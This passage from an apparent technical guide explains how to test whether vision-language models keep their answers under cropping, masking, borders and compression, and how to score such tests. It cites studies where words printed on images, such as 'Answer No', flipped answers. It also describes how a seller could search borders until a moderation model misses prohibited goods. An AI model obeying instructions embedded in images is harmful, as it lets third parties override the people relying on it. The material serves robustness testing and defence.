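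The two crops should have the same width and height, not just the same area, because the model may resize them. If the software pads each picture to a square and resizes it to 336 pixels wide, it multiplies lengths in the original photograph by 0.336 and lengths in either crop by 0.56, so everything in both crops appears about 1.7 times as large as in the resized photograph. If the tester had cropped tightly around the elephant but taken a wide strip of background for comparison, the two pictures would differ in scale as well as content.

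Some pictures have no matching pair of crops, because the crop that removes the target has to fit beside, above or below it, and a crop of the same size has to be large enough to hold the target. If a target of width b is centred in a picture of width W, the space on either side is (W − b)/2, which is at least b only if b is no more than W/3. The same limit applies to height. A central target that takes up more than a third of both the width and the height therefore has no matching pair, even with no safety gap. The method suits small or off-centre objects better than portraits.

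A bounding box can also miss some of the evidence. If the target is an elephant, its shadow, its reflection in a pond or a sign reading "Elephant enclosure" may lie outside the box. If people shown only the target-removing crop still give the original answer with good reason, the tester should discard that crop because enough evidence remains. Some questions need more than one box. For "Is the man taller than the woman?" the target includes both people, and for "How many birds are there?" it includes every bird.

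The answer should stay the same for the target-keeping crop, as long as the question does not depend on the frame. The elephant is right of centre in the full photograph, at 680 out of 1000 pixels, but exactly in the middle of the crop, so a question about left and right would need a different crop.

For the target-removing crop, the expected answer depends on the question:

- "Is there an elephant in this picture?" should get "no" if no other elephant remains, and "yes" if one does. The tester therefore needs boxes for all the elephants, including any that the dataset's labellers overlooked.
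- "What colour is the elephant?" should get "cannot tell", or a reply that no elephant is visible.
- "Is there an elephant in the room?" should also get "cannot tell", since the room extends beyond the crop.

Cropping can change the correct answer to a question about an object's presence from "yes" to "no", but not the reverse. With some other questions, it can change the answer from "no" to "yes", as when a crop removes a man's companions and the question is "Is the man alone in this picture?"

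Offering "cannot tell" as an option is fairer than forcing a choice, but a model may ignore it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) added an "unknown" option to yes/no questions and blacked out three-quarters of each picture's area. None of the seven open models chose "unknown" for more than 9% of the questions. When the researchers instead mixed the pictures heavily with random noise, two models chose it about 80% of the time and the other five chose it 16% of the time or less. A model that keeps answering "yes" after a crop may therefore be answering as if it had to choose yes or no, even when the prompt offers "cannot tell".

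### Interpreting the results

For a question like "Is there an elephant in this picture?", with no second elephant in view, there are four possible outcomes:

| | "Yes" after the target-removing crop | "No" after the target-removing crop |
|---|---|---|
| **"Yes" after the target-keeping crop** | The answer did not need the target | The answer followed the target |
| **"No" after the target-keeping crop** | The answer may have depended on the surroundings | The answer is fragile under cropping |

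If the answer is "yes" both times, it must have come from something other than the elephant's pixels. The remaining background may suggest a safari park, the model may tend to answer "yes" to such questions whatever the picture shows, or it may have been trained on the same photograph and question. Asking the question without a picture helps to identify a general tendency to answer "yes", and using newly taken photographs makes memorisation unlikely.

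If the model's answer changes to "no" on both the crop that removes the elephant and the crop that keeps it, this gives little evidence that the model used the elephant. Cropping may have changed the answer by altering the scale, the patch boundaries or the surroundings. The same effects explain some of the cases that look successful, where the answer happened to change only on the crop that removed the target.

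Across many pictures, the tester can allow for this by subtracting one rate from the other:

effect of the target = share changed by target-removing crops − share changed by target-keeping crops.

If crops that remove the target change 150 of 200 answers and crops that keep it change 30 of 200, the difference is 75% − 15% = 60 percentage points. The difference would be about zero for a model that changed its answers at random after any crop, and also for a model that never changed them.

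In the remaining outcome, the model answers "no" when the crop keeps the elephant and "yes" when the crop removes it. The first crop removes much of the background, while the second may keep the part that led the model to answer "yes". A few such cases could be chance, but many would suggest that the model relies on the surroundings.

All of this assumes that the original answer was right. If it was wrong, a crop that keeps the target may correct it by making the target larger. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested how much enlargement helps with questions about text in photographs. They grouped the questions by how much of the picture the answer's bounding box covered. Then, along with the original picture, they gave each model the smallest square crop around the box, resized to the model's input size. The percentages below are the models' accuracy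 without and with this crop.

| Model | Box under 0.5% of the picture | 0.5% to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12 → 56 | 20 → 52 | 36 → 46 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39 → 70 | 48 → 65 | 51 → 57 |
| Qwen-VL | 56 → 70 | 65 → 75 | 69 → 71 |
| GPT-4o | 66 → 76 | 73 → 81 | 69 → 72 |

The gains were generally largest for the smallest text. Zhang and colleagues also measured attention, which is how heavily a model weights each part of the picture when answering. The open models they examined gave extra weight to the right area even when their answers were wrong, so they had more trouble making out the details than finding them. Since each model still had the full photograph, the experiment does not show what would happen if the crop replaced it. The results are a good reason to record whether each answer was right or wrong before and after cropping, because a change from "STOR" to "STORE" counts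 as a flip even though it corrects an error.

*LookWise* (2026) warns that forcing a crop on a visually simple picture may mislead a model into a wrong answer. It compares the probabilities of the answer's tokens before and after cropping to decide when a closer view helps. Recording these probabilities is also useful in a paired test, because a crop can lower an answer's probability without changing the answer.

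### What happens when the evidence disappears

Researchers have more often removed evidence by editing the picture than by cropping it. In one of their two tests, Agarwal and colleagues erased objects that were irrelevant to the question, so the answer should have stayed the same. The three models they tested changed 17.9%, 7.9% and 6.5% of their answers. In one example, all the models named a balloon's colour correctly only after the researchers erased a pink umbrella.

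Agarwal and colleagues saw such corrections as a sign that models had relied on the irrelevant object. They argued that a random change would almost never produce the right answer out of 3,000 possible ones. But the right answer may often have been the model's second choice, so a small disturbance could be enough to make it the first. The editing network changed pixels as well as content, and vision-language models can change their answers after a shift of two pixels, so some of these flips may have come from the edit itself. Erasing and refilling an empty patch of wall would have been a useful comparison.

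The second test removed one instance of the object that the models had to count. If a model had counted four giraffes before, it should have counted three afterwards. The models broke this rule in 78% to 81% of cases. Only 39% to 50% of their original answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of poor counting than of any special insensitivity to missing objects. All three models are now mainly of historical interest.

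Lan and colleagues ran a similar test on much newer models. They took questions from POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in the picture, and kept those whose correct answer was "yes". Software located each object and made three variants of the image. The first blacked out only the object's pixels, leaving a black silhouette, and the second blacked out the whole bounding box. For the third, an image-editing model replaced the object with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

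| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Whole box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not reported |

A "yes" in the second column may be reasonable, because a black shape with a trunk and four legs is good evidence of an elephant, and many people would answer "yes" too. The box hides the outline, but a model could still guess that a black rectangle beside a table covers a dining chair. Replacement is the fairest of the three tests, because the picture then shows something else where the object used to be. Even with replacement, the models answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of the questions. These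 figures may overstate the problem if some pictures contained a second instance that the edit left in place, which would make "yes" correct.

Lan and colleagues also calculated log p(yes) − log p(no), which is the margin when the model answers "yes". It was largest for the original pictures and shrank after every edit to the object, but it usually stayed above zero, so a test that records only "yes" and "no" would not show this change. The models were using the object to some extent, though the rest of the picture was often enough to keep the answer at "yes".

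How many "yes" answers remain also depends on the questions. On MME, another collection of questions, blacking out the whole box lowered the rate of "yes" answers from 74–85% to 20–45%. The same models would look worse if tested only on POPE.

Even stronger models seem to struggle when a familiar object is missing a part. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited 118 photographs to remove an expected part, such as an aeroplane's engines, and had people reject failed or unnatural edits. They then asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models correctly reported the part as visible in 93% to 98% of cases with the original photographs, but correctly answered "not visible" in only 44% to 75% of cases after the edit.

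The middle option, "hard to see", complicates the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, 44%, but most of its errors were "hard to see" answers, which could be hedges. It made the more serious mistake of calling the missing part "clearly visible" in 16% of cases, the lowest rate of any model. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher, at 47%, but made that mistake in 52% of cases.

Guo and colleagues also tried to help the models by giving them, before the question, a made-up report from an object detector that had failed to find the part. This raised some models' scores by up to 17 points but left all of them below 75%. Letting three models crop the picture or adjust its contrast themselves changed their scores by about four points or less. In one case, a model cropped in on an aeroplane's tail, which clearly lacked its horizontal stabiliser, and attributed the absence to the crop.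 The set of pictures is small and the researchers chose it to expose a weakness, so, as they warn, these rates do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

Blurring removes evidence more gradually than cropping out the target. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the pictures in twelve question sets step by step and found that a substantial fraction of three models' answers stayed the same even under the strongest blur and still earned credit. A blurred elephant may remain recognisable from its size and colour, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence here than after a crop that removes the target. Zhou and colleagues also found that they could read the information needed for the right answer from the models' intermediate layers, although it had little effect on the output until the last layers. An answer that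 stays the same after the target is removed therefore does not prove that the model failed to register the target in the original picture, because it may have given the same answer for other reasons.

### Cropping compared with masking

Masking, which means painting over part of a picture, keeps everything else at the same size and in the same place. For most models, the visible parts then fall on the same patches as before, which is an advantage over cropping. But the painted area also carries information, because a silhouette reveals the object's shape and a rectangle reveals that something is hidden and roughly how large it is. In the results from Lan and colleagues, blacking out the whole box instead of just the object lowered the rate of "yes" answers on POPE by a further 10 to 31 points. Part of that drop probably comes from losing the outline and part from losing the object's immediate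 surroundings, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

Cropping leaves no painted patch, and cropped photographs are common, but cropping also changes scale and position and removes much more than the target. The results from Jimenez and colleagues suggest that these side effects can lower accuracy. LXMERT, the most accurate of their models, got 69.6% of the original questions right, 66.3% after the software painted over the background and 61.8% after it cropped the background away. The crop was the smallest rectangle that held all the relevant boxes, so it showed at least as much of the photograph as the painted version did. Missing content therefore cannot explain the extra loss, which more likely came from the new size, shape and position. Four of the other five models also did worse on crops than on painted pictures, though by less than two points.

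Each method needs its own control. The control for a crop that removes the target is a crop of the same size that keeps it. The control for a mask is a patch of the same shape and colour over an irrelevant part of the picture, which shows whether the patch alone changes the answer. Replacing the target with a plausible background avoids both the patch and the change of scale, but the editing software may leave traces or alter something else, so a person has to inspect the result.

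Removing an object by editing and removing it by cropping can also call for different answers. If an editor replaces the only elephant with grass, "no" is right whether the question is about the picture or the scene it appears to show. After a crop, the elephant may still be standing just outside the frame, so "no" is right about the picture but may be wrong about the scene. The model's explanation that the missing stabiliser had been cropped out was wrong for that aeroplane, but it would be sensible in a cropping test. The question should therefore ask what is visible in the picture. Otherwise, a model could answer correctly about the scene and be marked wrong.

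## Why should an irrelevant border not reverse a confident answer?

A plain black border covers none of the photograph, so every pixel showing the two butterflies remains until the model's software resizes the file. The border also adds no information about butterflies. If a model was 95% sure of "yes" without the border, it should be about 95% sure with it. Probability theory makes this precise and also shows why reversing a confident answer is a much bigger mistake than reversing a doubtful one.

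### How much evidence a reversal would need

The odds of "yes" are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", so a probability of 95% means odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Bayes' rule describes how the odds should change when someone who has already seen the photograph learns that it also has a border:

odds with border = odds without border × P(border | photograph, "yes" is right) / P(border | photograph, "no" is right).

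The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a tester adds the same black border to every photograph, both probabilities in it are 1. If the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to add the border, both are 1/2. In either case the ratio is 1, so the border should not change the odds.

The rule also works backwards. Given the probabilities before and after, one can calculate the likelihood ratio that would have justified the change.

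| Probability of "yes" without border | With border | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 0.92 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 20% | 1/16 |
| 95% | 5% | 1/361 |
| 99% | 1% | 1/9,801 |

A border would justify moving from 95% "yes" to 95% "no" only if it were 361 times as common on photographs where "no" is right as on otherwise identical-looking photographs where "yes" is right. A model that makes this move in effect treats a blank frame as very strong evidence. Moving from 51% to 49% takes almost no evidence, and a little blur from resizing could cause it. Any system that has to pick one answer will have some borderline cases like this.

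With two options, the log-odds are log p(yes) − log p(no), so a tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the implied ratio for every picture. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) uses a related measure, the change in one answer's log-probability between the clean image and each of 78 altered copies. This measure captures only half of a symmetrical reversal. When "yes" falls from 95% to 5%, its log-probability drops by 2.9, but the log-odds drop by 5.9 because "no" rises from 5% to 95%.

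Anyone who uses the model's 95% as a probability, for example to decide which answers a person should check, needs it to follow the rules of probability, even though nobody built these models to follow Bayes' rule. The processing described earlier explains how a border can disturb nearly every patch the encoder receives, and so how a reversal might happen, but it does not remove that need.

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is harder to judge, because the probability of its final word depends on everything it has already written. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the text that two open models produced for an original picture and for a slightly altered copy that changed the answer. At some points, the model's preferred next token differed even though the preceding text was the same. At 93.0% of these points, the two most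 likely tokens were less than 0.3 apart in probability, compared with 11.7% of the points where the preferred token stayed the same. In one example, the texts for two nearly identical robot pictures first differed where one had "a new task" and the other had "another task", and they ended in different answers.

So a reversal that looks confident at the final token can begin as a near-tie. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of starting a line of reasoning that ends in "yes" and a 49% chance of starting one that ends in "no", each with 95% confidence. Over many runs it answers "yes" about 50.9% of the time. If a border swaps the two starting probabilities, this falls to 49.1%, which needs a likelihood ratio of only 0.93. But if the tester has switched off randomness and looks only at the final token, the same change appears to need a ratio of 1/361. For models that reason in text, agreement over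 repeated runs is therefore a better measure of confidence here than the final token's probability.

### What contradictory answers imply about errors

A second argument doesn't depend on probabilities at all. If a yes/no question has one right answer and the border leaves it unchanged, a model that answers "yes" to one copy and "no" to the other must be wrong once. Let e₁ be the error rate on clean images, e₂ the error rate on bordered images, f the share of images on which the two answers differ, and s the share on which the model gives the same wrong answer twice. Every image in f adds one error and every image in s adds two, so

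e₁ + e₂ = f + 2s, and therefore e₁ + e₂ ≥ f.

A tester can measure how often a border changes a model's answers without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose a supplier has shown that a model makes errors on 2% of clean images, and adding a border changes 10% of its answers. The error rate on the bordered images must then be between 8% and 12%.

With more than two options, two different answers can both be wrong, so the equation no longer holds. The inequality still does, but it can be very loose. Wani and colleagues padded or cropped multiple-choice pictures by up to 16 pixels a side and tested the small model Qwen3-VL-2B on 27,944 of these variants. It went from right to wrong on 725 and from wrong to right on 642, so its accuracy only fell from 61.7% to 61.4%. About 6.5% of its answers changed, so the two error rates must add up to at least 6.5%. They actually add up to 77%, because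 the model repeatedly got the same pictures wrong. The bound is most useful for a model that is supposed to be right nearly all the time.

A model is calibrated if 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. When it answers "yes" to one copy of an image and "no" to the other, each with 95% confidence, exactly one answer is right, so its accuracy over all such pairs is 50%.

That does not prove that the model is badly calibrated overall, since the tester chose these pairs because their answers disagree. Suppose a model gives every answer with 95% confidence, on clean and bordered copies alike, and 5% of its answers are wrong. Each reversal means at least one of the two answers is wrong, so up to 10% of the images could reverse at that error rate. At 99% confidence, with 1% of answers wrong, the limit is 2%. Within these limits, a model can be calibrated on average and still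 be badly overconfident about particular pictures, which anyone can find by testing it on both copies.

### Have researchers seen confident reversals?

Shifting the butterfly photograph by two pixels caused a large change in confidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues plot the probabilities without giving values, so it is unclear whether both answers would pass a threshold such as 95%. Rewording the question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" also produced a "no", so the wording could change this answer as well as the border-like change to the picture.

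The example uses a shift instead of a border, but the argument from evidence applies to both, because whoever shifts the picture does so regardless of how many butterflies it shows. Adding a border can also shrink the photograph, which the shift did not do, so the shift is the cleaner test in that respect.

There appears to be no published count of how often a border alone causes a confident reversal. Several studies come close:

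- Saxena and colleagues tested borders separately from other changes, but scored accuracy. On MMBench, a broad set of questions about pictures, a border was never among the five most harmful changes for any of nine models at any severity. On the harder MMMU-Pro, a small border cost Molmo2-4B 0.9 percentage points. These small losses don't show how many answers changed.
- Rosenfeld and colleagues shrank pictures to 90% and filled the space around them with black or white. This changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on one question set, but that figure counts doubtful and confident answers alike.
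- Wani and colleagues recorded both flips and margins. They give an average margin for one kind of flip, in which a model had wrongly reported an object and then, after some change to the picture, answered "no". The average value of log p(yes) − log p(no) was about −0.96, which corresponds to 72% confidence in "no". A 95% "no" would need −2.94.

The last result suggests that a typical flip is less dramatic than the butterfly example, although that result covers many kinds of change and an average can hide extreme cases. Evidence from text supports this. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small changes to French questions and grouped six text-only models' correct answers by the gap in probability between the top two options. The answers with the smallest gaps were the most likely to become wrong. Confident reversals under a border are therefore probably much rarer than flips in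 general, and reporting only the total number of flips doesn't show how many were confident reversals.

The count would also depend heavily on the measure of confidence. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), models answered questions about space and physics, then received further messages, such as three identical assertions of a different answer, and answered again. Many answers changed, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any version of the test. In one version, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average went from 0.982 to 0.978. If a model states 98% confidence in almost every answer, nearly every flip will count as a confident reversal, so a count based on stated confidence would add little to the ordinary flip rate.

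### When a border does matter

The argument assumes that the border adds no information about the answer once the photograph is known, but some borders do. A white frame with sprocket holes suggests that a picture was taken on film, and a dark edge suggests that somebody scanned it. On an X-ray, a letter L near the edge may be the best evidence that the hand is a left hand, so it could justify reversing a confident answer.

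Most borders that carry information are much weaker evidence than that. Suppose a hospital's portable scanner leaves a distinctive edge, and doctors use it mainly for very ill patients, so the edge is three times as common on X-rays that show pneumonia as on those that don't. If the model was 95% sure that there was no pneumonia, the edge should raise the probability of pneumonia from 5% to about 14%. The increase should be smaller if the lungs in the X-ray already show how ill the patient is. The likelihood ratio should include only the evidence that the border adds to the rest of the picture, and a film frame around a clear picture of two butterflies adds no evidence about how many butterflies there are.

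The model's input doesn't show that a tester added the border, so a fake film frame could reasonably lead to a wrong answer about a photograph's age. Single-colour borders avoid most of this problem.

Printed words need separate treatment because some are evidence about the picture, such as the caption "Two monarchs, July 2019" (which may be false), while others are instructions, such as "Answer No", that give no information about butterflies. When Rosenfeld and colleagues printed "Answer 'No'" in red near the centre of pictures, accuracy on questions whose right answer was "yes" fell from 73% to 52%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, changed its answer on 92% of images for at least one of several printed phrases, compared with 18% for padding and cropping. One of the phrases told the model to answer "I don't know", so some answers may have changed because the model followed that instruction,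 not because it misread the picture.

Wani and colleagues measured the effect of words separately from the effect of the box they were printed in. Boxes that named an answer the model had not chosen changed 19.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, compared with 6.4% for boxes of random characters and 4.3% for empty boxes, so most of the effect of the first kind of box came from its words. The figure for empty boxes isn't a direct estimate for borders, because an empty box can cover part of the photograph and a border can't.

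Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, found a similar difference when they added irrelevant material to science questions. An unrelated picture lowered InternVL2-2B's accuracy by 4.6 points, and an irrelevant or misleading hint lowered it by 9.1 points. For GPT-4o, the losses were 0.5 and 2.0 points. The hints were part of the question rather than printed on a picture, and some contradicted known facts, so they were not merely irrelevant. Even so, a border with text on it should be treated as a different transformation from a blank one.

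A border can also change the answer to a question about the frame. Suppose a dog stands 550 pixels from the left edge of a photograph 1000 pixels wide, just to the right of the centre. If we add 200 pixels to the right side only, the centre moves to 600 and the dog is left of it. A border of equal width on all sides avoids this.

Models do seem to depend on position within the frame for questions about position. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), shifting the position codes attached to the image patches by half the grid reversed 78% to 84% of the left–right answers examined. A thin border shifts the picture far less. Questions about position also don't account for most of the instability. When Rosenfeld and colleagues padded and cropped pictures from a broad question set, at least one variant changed the answer for 26% of questions about spatial relations, 30%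 of counting questions and 35% of questions about text.

The high figure for text is consistent with another objection, that a border can make the target too small to see. Suppose the letters on a sign are 40 pixels high in a 1000-pixel photograph. If the model shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, the encoder receives letters about 13 pixels high. With a 1000-pixel border on every side, they would be only 4.5 pixels high and probably unreadable. A 16-pixel border shrinks them by just 3%, which can rarely justify a reversed answer.

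If the border does make the target unreadable, confidence should fall towards what one would guess without seeing the target. NaturalBench, one of the question sets that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so the question alone favours neither. A model that gave "yes" a 95% probability should then drop towards 50%, but not go on to 95% "no", because an unreadable target is not evidence for "no".

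For other questions, the starting guess strongly favors one answer. Few carpets have a hairpin on them, so someone who can no longer make out small objects may reasonably switch from "yes, there is a hairpin" to "probably not". If hairpins appear in 5% of such pictures, someone who was 95% sure of "yes" should become 95% sure of "no" after losing the evidence. "Cannot tell" would be a better answer if the prompt allows it, though Lan and colleagues found that many models rarely choose it.

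A tester can check this explanation by asking the same question about a blank image. If lost evidence causes the flips, most of the changed answers should match the model's answer for the blank image. On questions about whether an object is present, the models that Wani and colleagues tested answered "no" for nearly every blank image. Rotation and rescaling mainly turned correct "yes" answers into "no", as expected if evidence was lost. Text overlays and crop-based changes more often turned correct "no" answers into "yes", which lost evidence does not explain.

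### When someone chooses the border

So far, the tester has added the border without regard to the answer. But someone who wants a particular answer can try many borders and submit the picture with whichever one works. For example, an online marketplace might use a model to check whether photographs show prohibited goods. A seller could vary the border's width and colour until the model answers "no". That border might be evidence of the seller's motives, but it is not evidence that the goods are no longer in the photograph.

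An average flip rate understates this risk. In the test by Wani and colleagues, padding or cropping changed 6.5% of answers, but 16.9% of images had at least one changed answer among their eight variants. If flips were independent, about 42% of images would have had one, from 1 − (1 − 0.065)⁸. The actual share is much lower because flips cluster on the same fragile images. The seller could therefore succeed quickly with a fragile photograph, but would fail with many others however many borders they tried.

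Such searches can take few model calls. Jung and colleagues needed about 13 per picture on average to look for a variant that changed the answer, counting failed searches. They varied properties such as exposure, blur and compression, but did not test borders. A seller without access to the marketplace's model could practise on a free one, though what worked there might not work on the marketplace's model. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared which images were stable for different models and found a correlation of 0.35 between two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, but only 0.11 between the larger one and LLaVA-1.5.

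Sending doubtful answers to a person gives only partial protection. If the marketplace reviews every answer below 95% confidence, it will catch a photograph that a border moves from 51% "yes" to 49% "yes", but not one that goes from 95% "yes" to 95% "no". The operator therefore needs to know how many pictures can be given a confident wrong answer by adding some border. Testing a fixed list of borders gives only a lower limit on that number.

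## How is a stability test run and scored?

The hard part of running a stability test is keeping everything except the alteration the same between the request with the clean photograph and the one with the altered copy. This section's running example is an invented test of whether a 50-pixel black border changes a model's answers. It uses 500 photographs of 1000 by 1000 pixels, each with one four-option question, and a model that resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels.

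The tester works through these steps:

1. Choose photographs and questions, leaving out any whose right answer the border could change.
2. Fix the transformations and their strengths before looking at any results.
3. Make every variant from the same clean image.
4. Send each file with identical wording and settings, in a new conversation.
5. Convert each reply into one of the four options and record the model's confidence in it.
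6. Send control files that share some of the border's side effects but not others.
7. Compare each answer with the answer for the clean version of the same photograph.

### Choosing pictures and strengths

The photographs should resemble those the model will receive in use. Sampling questions at random within each category preserves the full collection's mix of categories. Saxena and colleagues drew 869 of MMBench's 4,329 questions this way. They needed a smaller set because they ran each question 135 times per model: 133 times with altered pictures, once with the clean picture and once with no picture.

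The table below lists suggested strengths for a first test. The values in the last three columns come from Saxena and colleagues, and the "very mild" column adds changes that many people would not notice.

| Transformation | Very mild | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 90 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Scale (multiplies width and height) | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Rotation, in both directions | 1° | 5° | 15° | 30° |
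| Darkening (multiplies pixel values) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Brightening (multiplies pixel values) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Black border, pixels per side | 4 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| White, mid-grey or average-colour border, pixels per side | – | – | 30 | – |

This grid has 31 variants per photograph, so 500 photographs need 15,500 requests, not counting controls. Testing the other border colours at only one width saves nine variants.

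A 60-pixel border adds 6% of the width on each side of a 1000-pixel-wide photograph but 20% on each side of a 300-pixel-wide one. Testers can avoid this difference by first resizing all the photographs to the same size and using the resized versions as the clean images. If the model reads the picture in cells of 28 pixels, they can also compare borders of 28 and 42 pixels, since only the 28-pixel border keeps the photograph aligned with the cells.

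A tester who tries twenty borders, picks the one with the highest flip rate and reports that rate from the same photographs will exaggerate the problem, because the border came out highest partly by luck. Choosing settings on a separate set of photographs avoids this.

### Making the variants and asking the question

Software should decode each photograph once, turn it upright and save it as a PNG, a format that preserves every pixel value, so that every variant starts from the same pixels. If the tester saved a padded copy as a JPEG, the test would measure the combined effect of padding and compression.

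Some transformations involve chance, such as cropping at a random position. A seed is a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Saxena and colleagues gave picture number i the seed (1234 × 1000003 + i) mod 2³². Every model therefore received the same altered pictures, but the random choices varied from picture to picture. The tester should also record the software versions and the interpolation method, which can change the pixels.

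The question, the order of the options and the position of the image in the message all stay fixed. Clean and altered pictures are best sent in random order. If all the clean pictures go out on Monday and all the bordered ones on Tuesday, an update to the service on Monday night will look like an effect of the border.

Short replies are the easiest to compare. Saxena and colleagues' prompt included the instruction "Respond with only the letter of the correct option." Rosenfeld and colleagues ignored differences in capitalization, trailing full stops and spaces, so "Yes." and "yes" counted as the same answer. The tester should settle other rules in advance, such as whether "four" matches "4". A refusal or an unreadable reply should count as a separate answer, because dropping it would hide cases where a change to the image, such as an added border, stopped the model from answering.

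To measure confidence, Wani and colleagues calculated the log-probability the model gives each option after reading the image and question, and took the highest-scoring option as its answer. This avoids random sampling and formatting problems, but it can misrepresent a model. Qwen3-VL-32B got only 44.1% of questions right under this scoring, compared with 65.7% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Wani and colleagues link the low figure to the scoring method and don't rely on that model for their conclusions. A sensible check is to compare the highest-scoring options with answers the model writes for a sample of the questions.

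### Why the same file can get two answers

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each token. The same file and question often produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs at this setting. It also reports that no hosted service currently guarantees identical results.

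Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the scores a model gives to tokens, which can swap the order of two tokens that are almost tied.

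The effect is easy to see in long outputs. *GYROval* describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero. All 1,000 texts were identical when the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *GYROval*, such settings reduce the server's throughput by about a third.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how close a tie has to be for batching to change a model's preferred token. They ran texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text-only model, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and compared its preferred next token at 32,640 points. Batching changed the token at 62 of them (0.19%). At each of those 62 points, the log-probabilities of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart, which for two options means a split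 no wider than about 51% to 49%. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed nothing.

The number of flips depends heavily on the number format. In a second measurement, float16 gave 45 flips, the coarser bfloat16 gave 320, and the much finer float32 gave none. With bfloat16, about one gap in a thousand moved by 0.375 or more. A shift of 0.375 is enough to overturn a 59–41 split, but far less than the 5.9 needed to go from 95% "yes" to 95% "no". If vision-language models behave similarly, rounding is unlikely to cause a confident reversal in a one-word answer.

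Rounding is more likely to change a longer answer. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model write out solutions to school maths problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed in at least one token between single and batched runs. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that repeated runs vary most for reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long text.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which they tested on text questions. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably depending on which other requests were in the batch, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The researchers suggest that a tester might estimate this variation from the probabilities in a single run, which would avoid many repeat runs.

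Repeated runs are still safer for commercial models. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test of vision-language models, put the same 210 questions to five commercial models five times each. The reported spread in accuracy ranged from ±1.7 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to ±4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Variation of that size could easily hide a real two-point effect from adding a border, or suggest an effect where there is none.

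A tester can correct for this by sending both the clean and the bordered file twice. For a yes/no question, let p be the chance that the model answers "yes" to the clean image and q the chance that it does so with the border. One clean run and one bordered run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two clean runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two bordered runs with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

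p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

If p = 0.51 and q = 0.49, random sampling makes a clean and a bordered run disagree about half the time, but the correction reduces the disagreement rate to 0.0004. If p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the corrected rate is 0.81. In the invented test, suppose the border changes 40 of 500 answers (8%), while sending the same file again changes 1% of answers for both clean and bordered pictures. The border then accounts for about 7 of the 8 percentage points.

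The repeat runs should include variants as well as clean images. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had a clear effect on prompts of 256 tokens but none on prompts of 512. Resizing an image can change its number of visual tokens, so a variant's answers may differ between runs even when the clean image's answers do not.

Temperature zero also hides how close a decision was, because a model that favors "yes" by 51% to 49% answers "yes" every time. If users will get answers at a higher temperature, the tester should run at least part of the test at that setting. The tester can't always choose the temperature. Saxena and colleagues had to use 0.6 for two reasoning models.

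### Separating the border from its side effects

The first control after the repeat runs is a lossless re-save. The tester opens the clean file, saves it again as a PNG and sends the new file to the model. Every pixel is the same, so if the answers change more often than in the repeat runs, the cause is how software handles the file. The software may have lost the tag that turns the picture upright, for example, or treated transparent areas differently.

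Adding a border can also shrink the photograph and move it across the patch grid. Two further controls separate these effects, but their design depends on how the model resizes pictures.

| Control | Model that keeps the picture's size | Model with a fixed input size |
|---|---|---|
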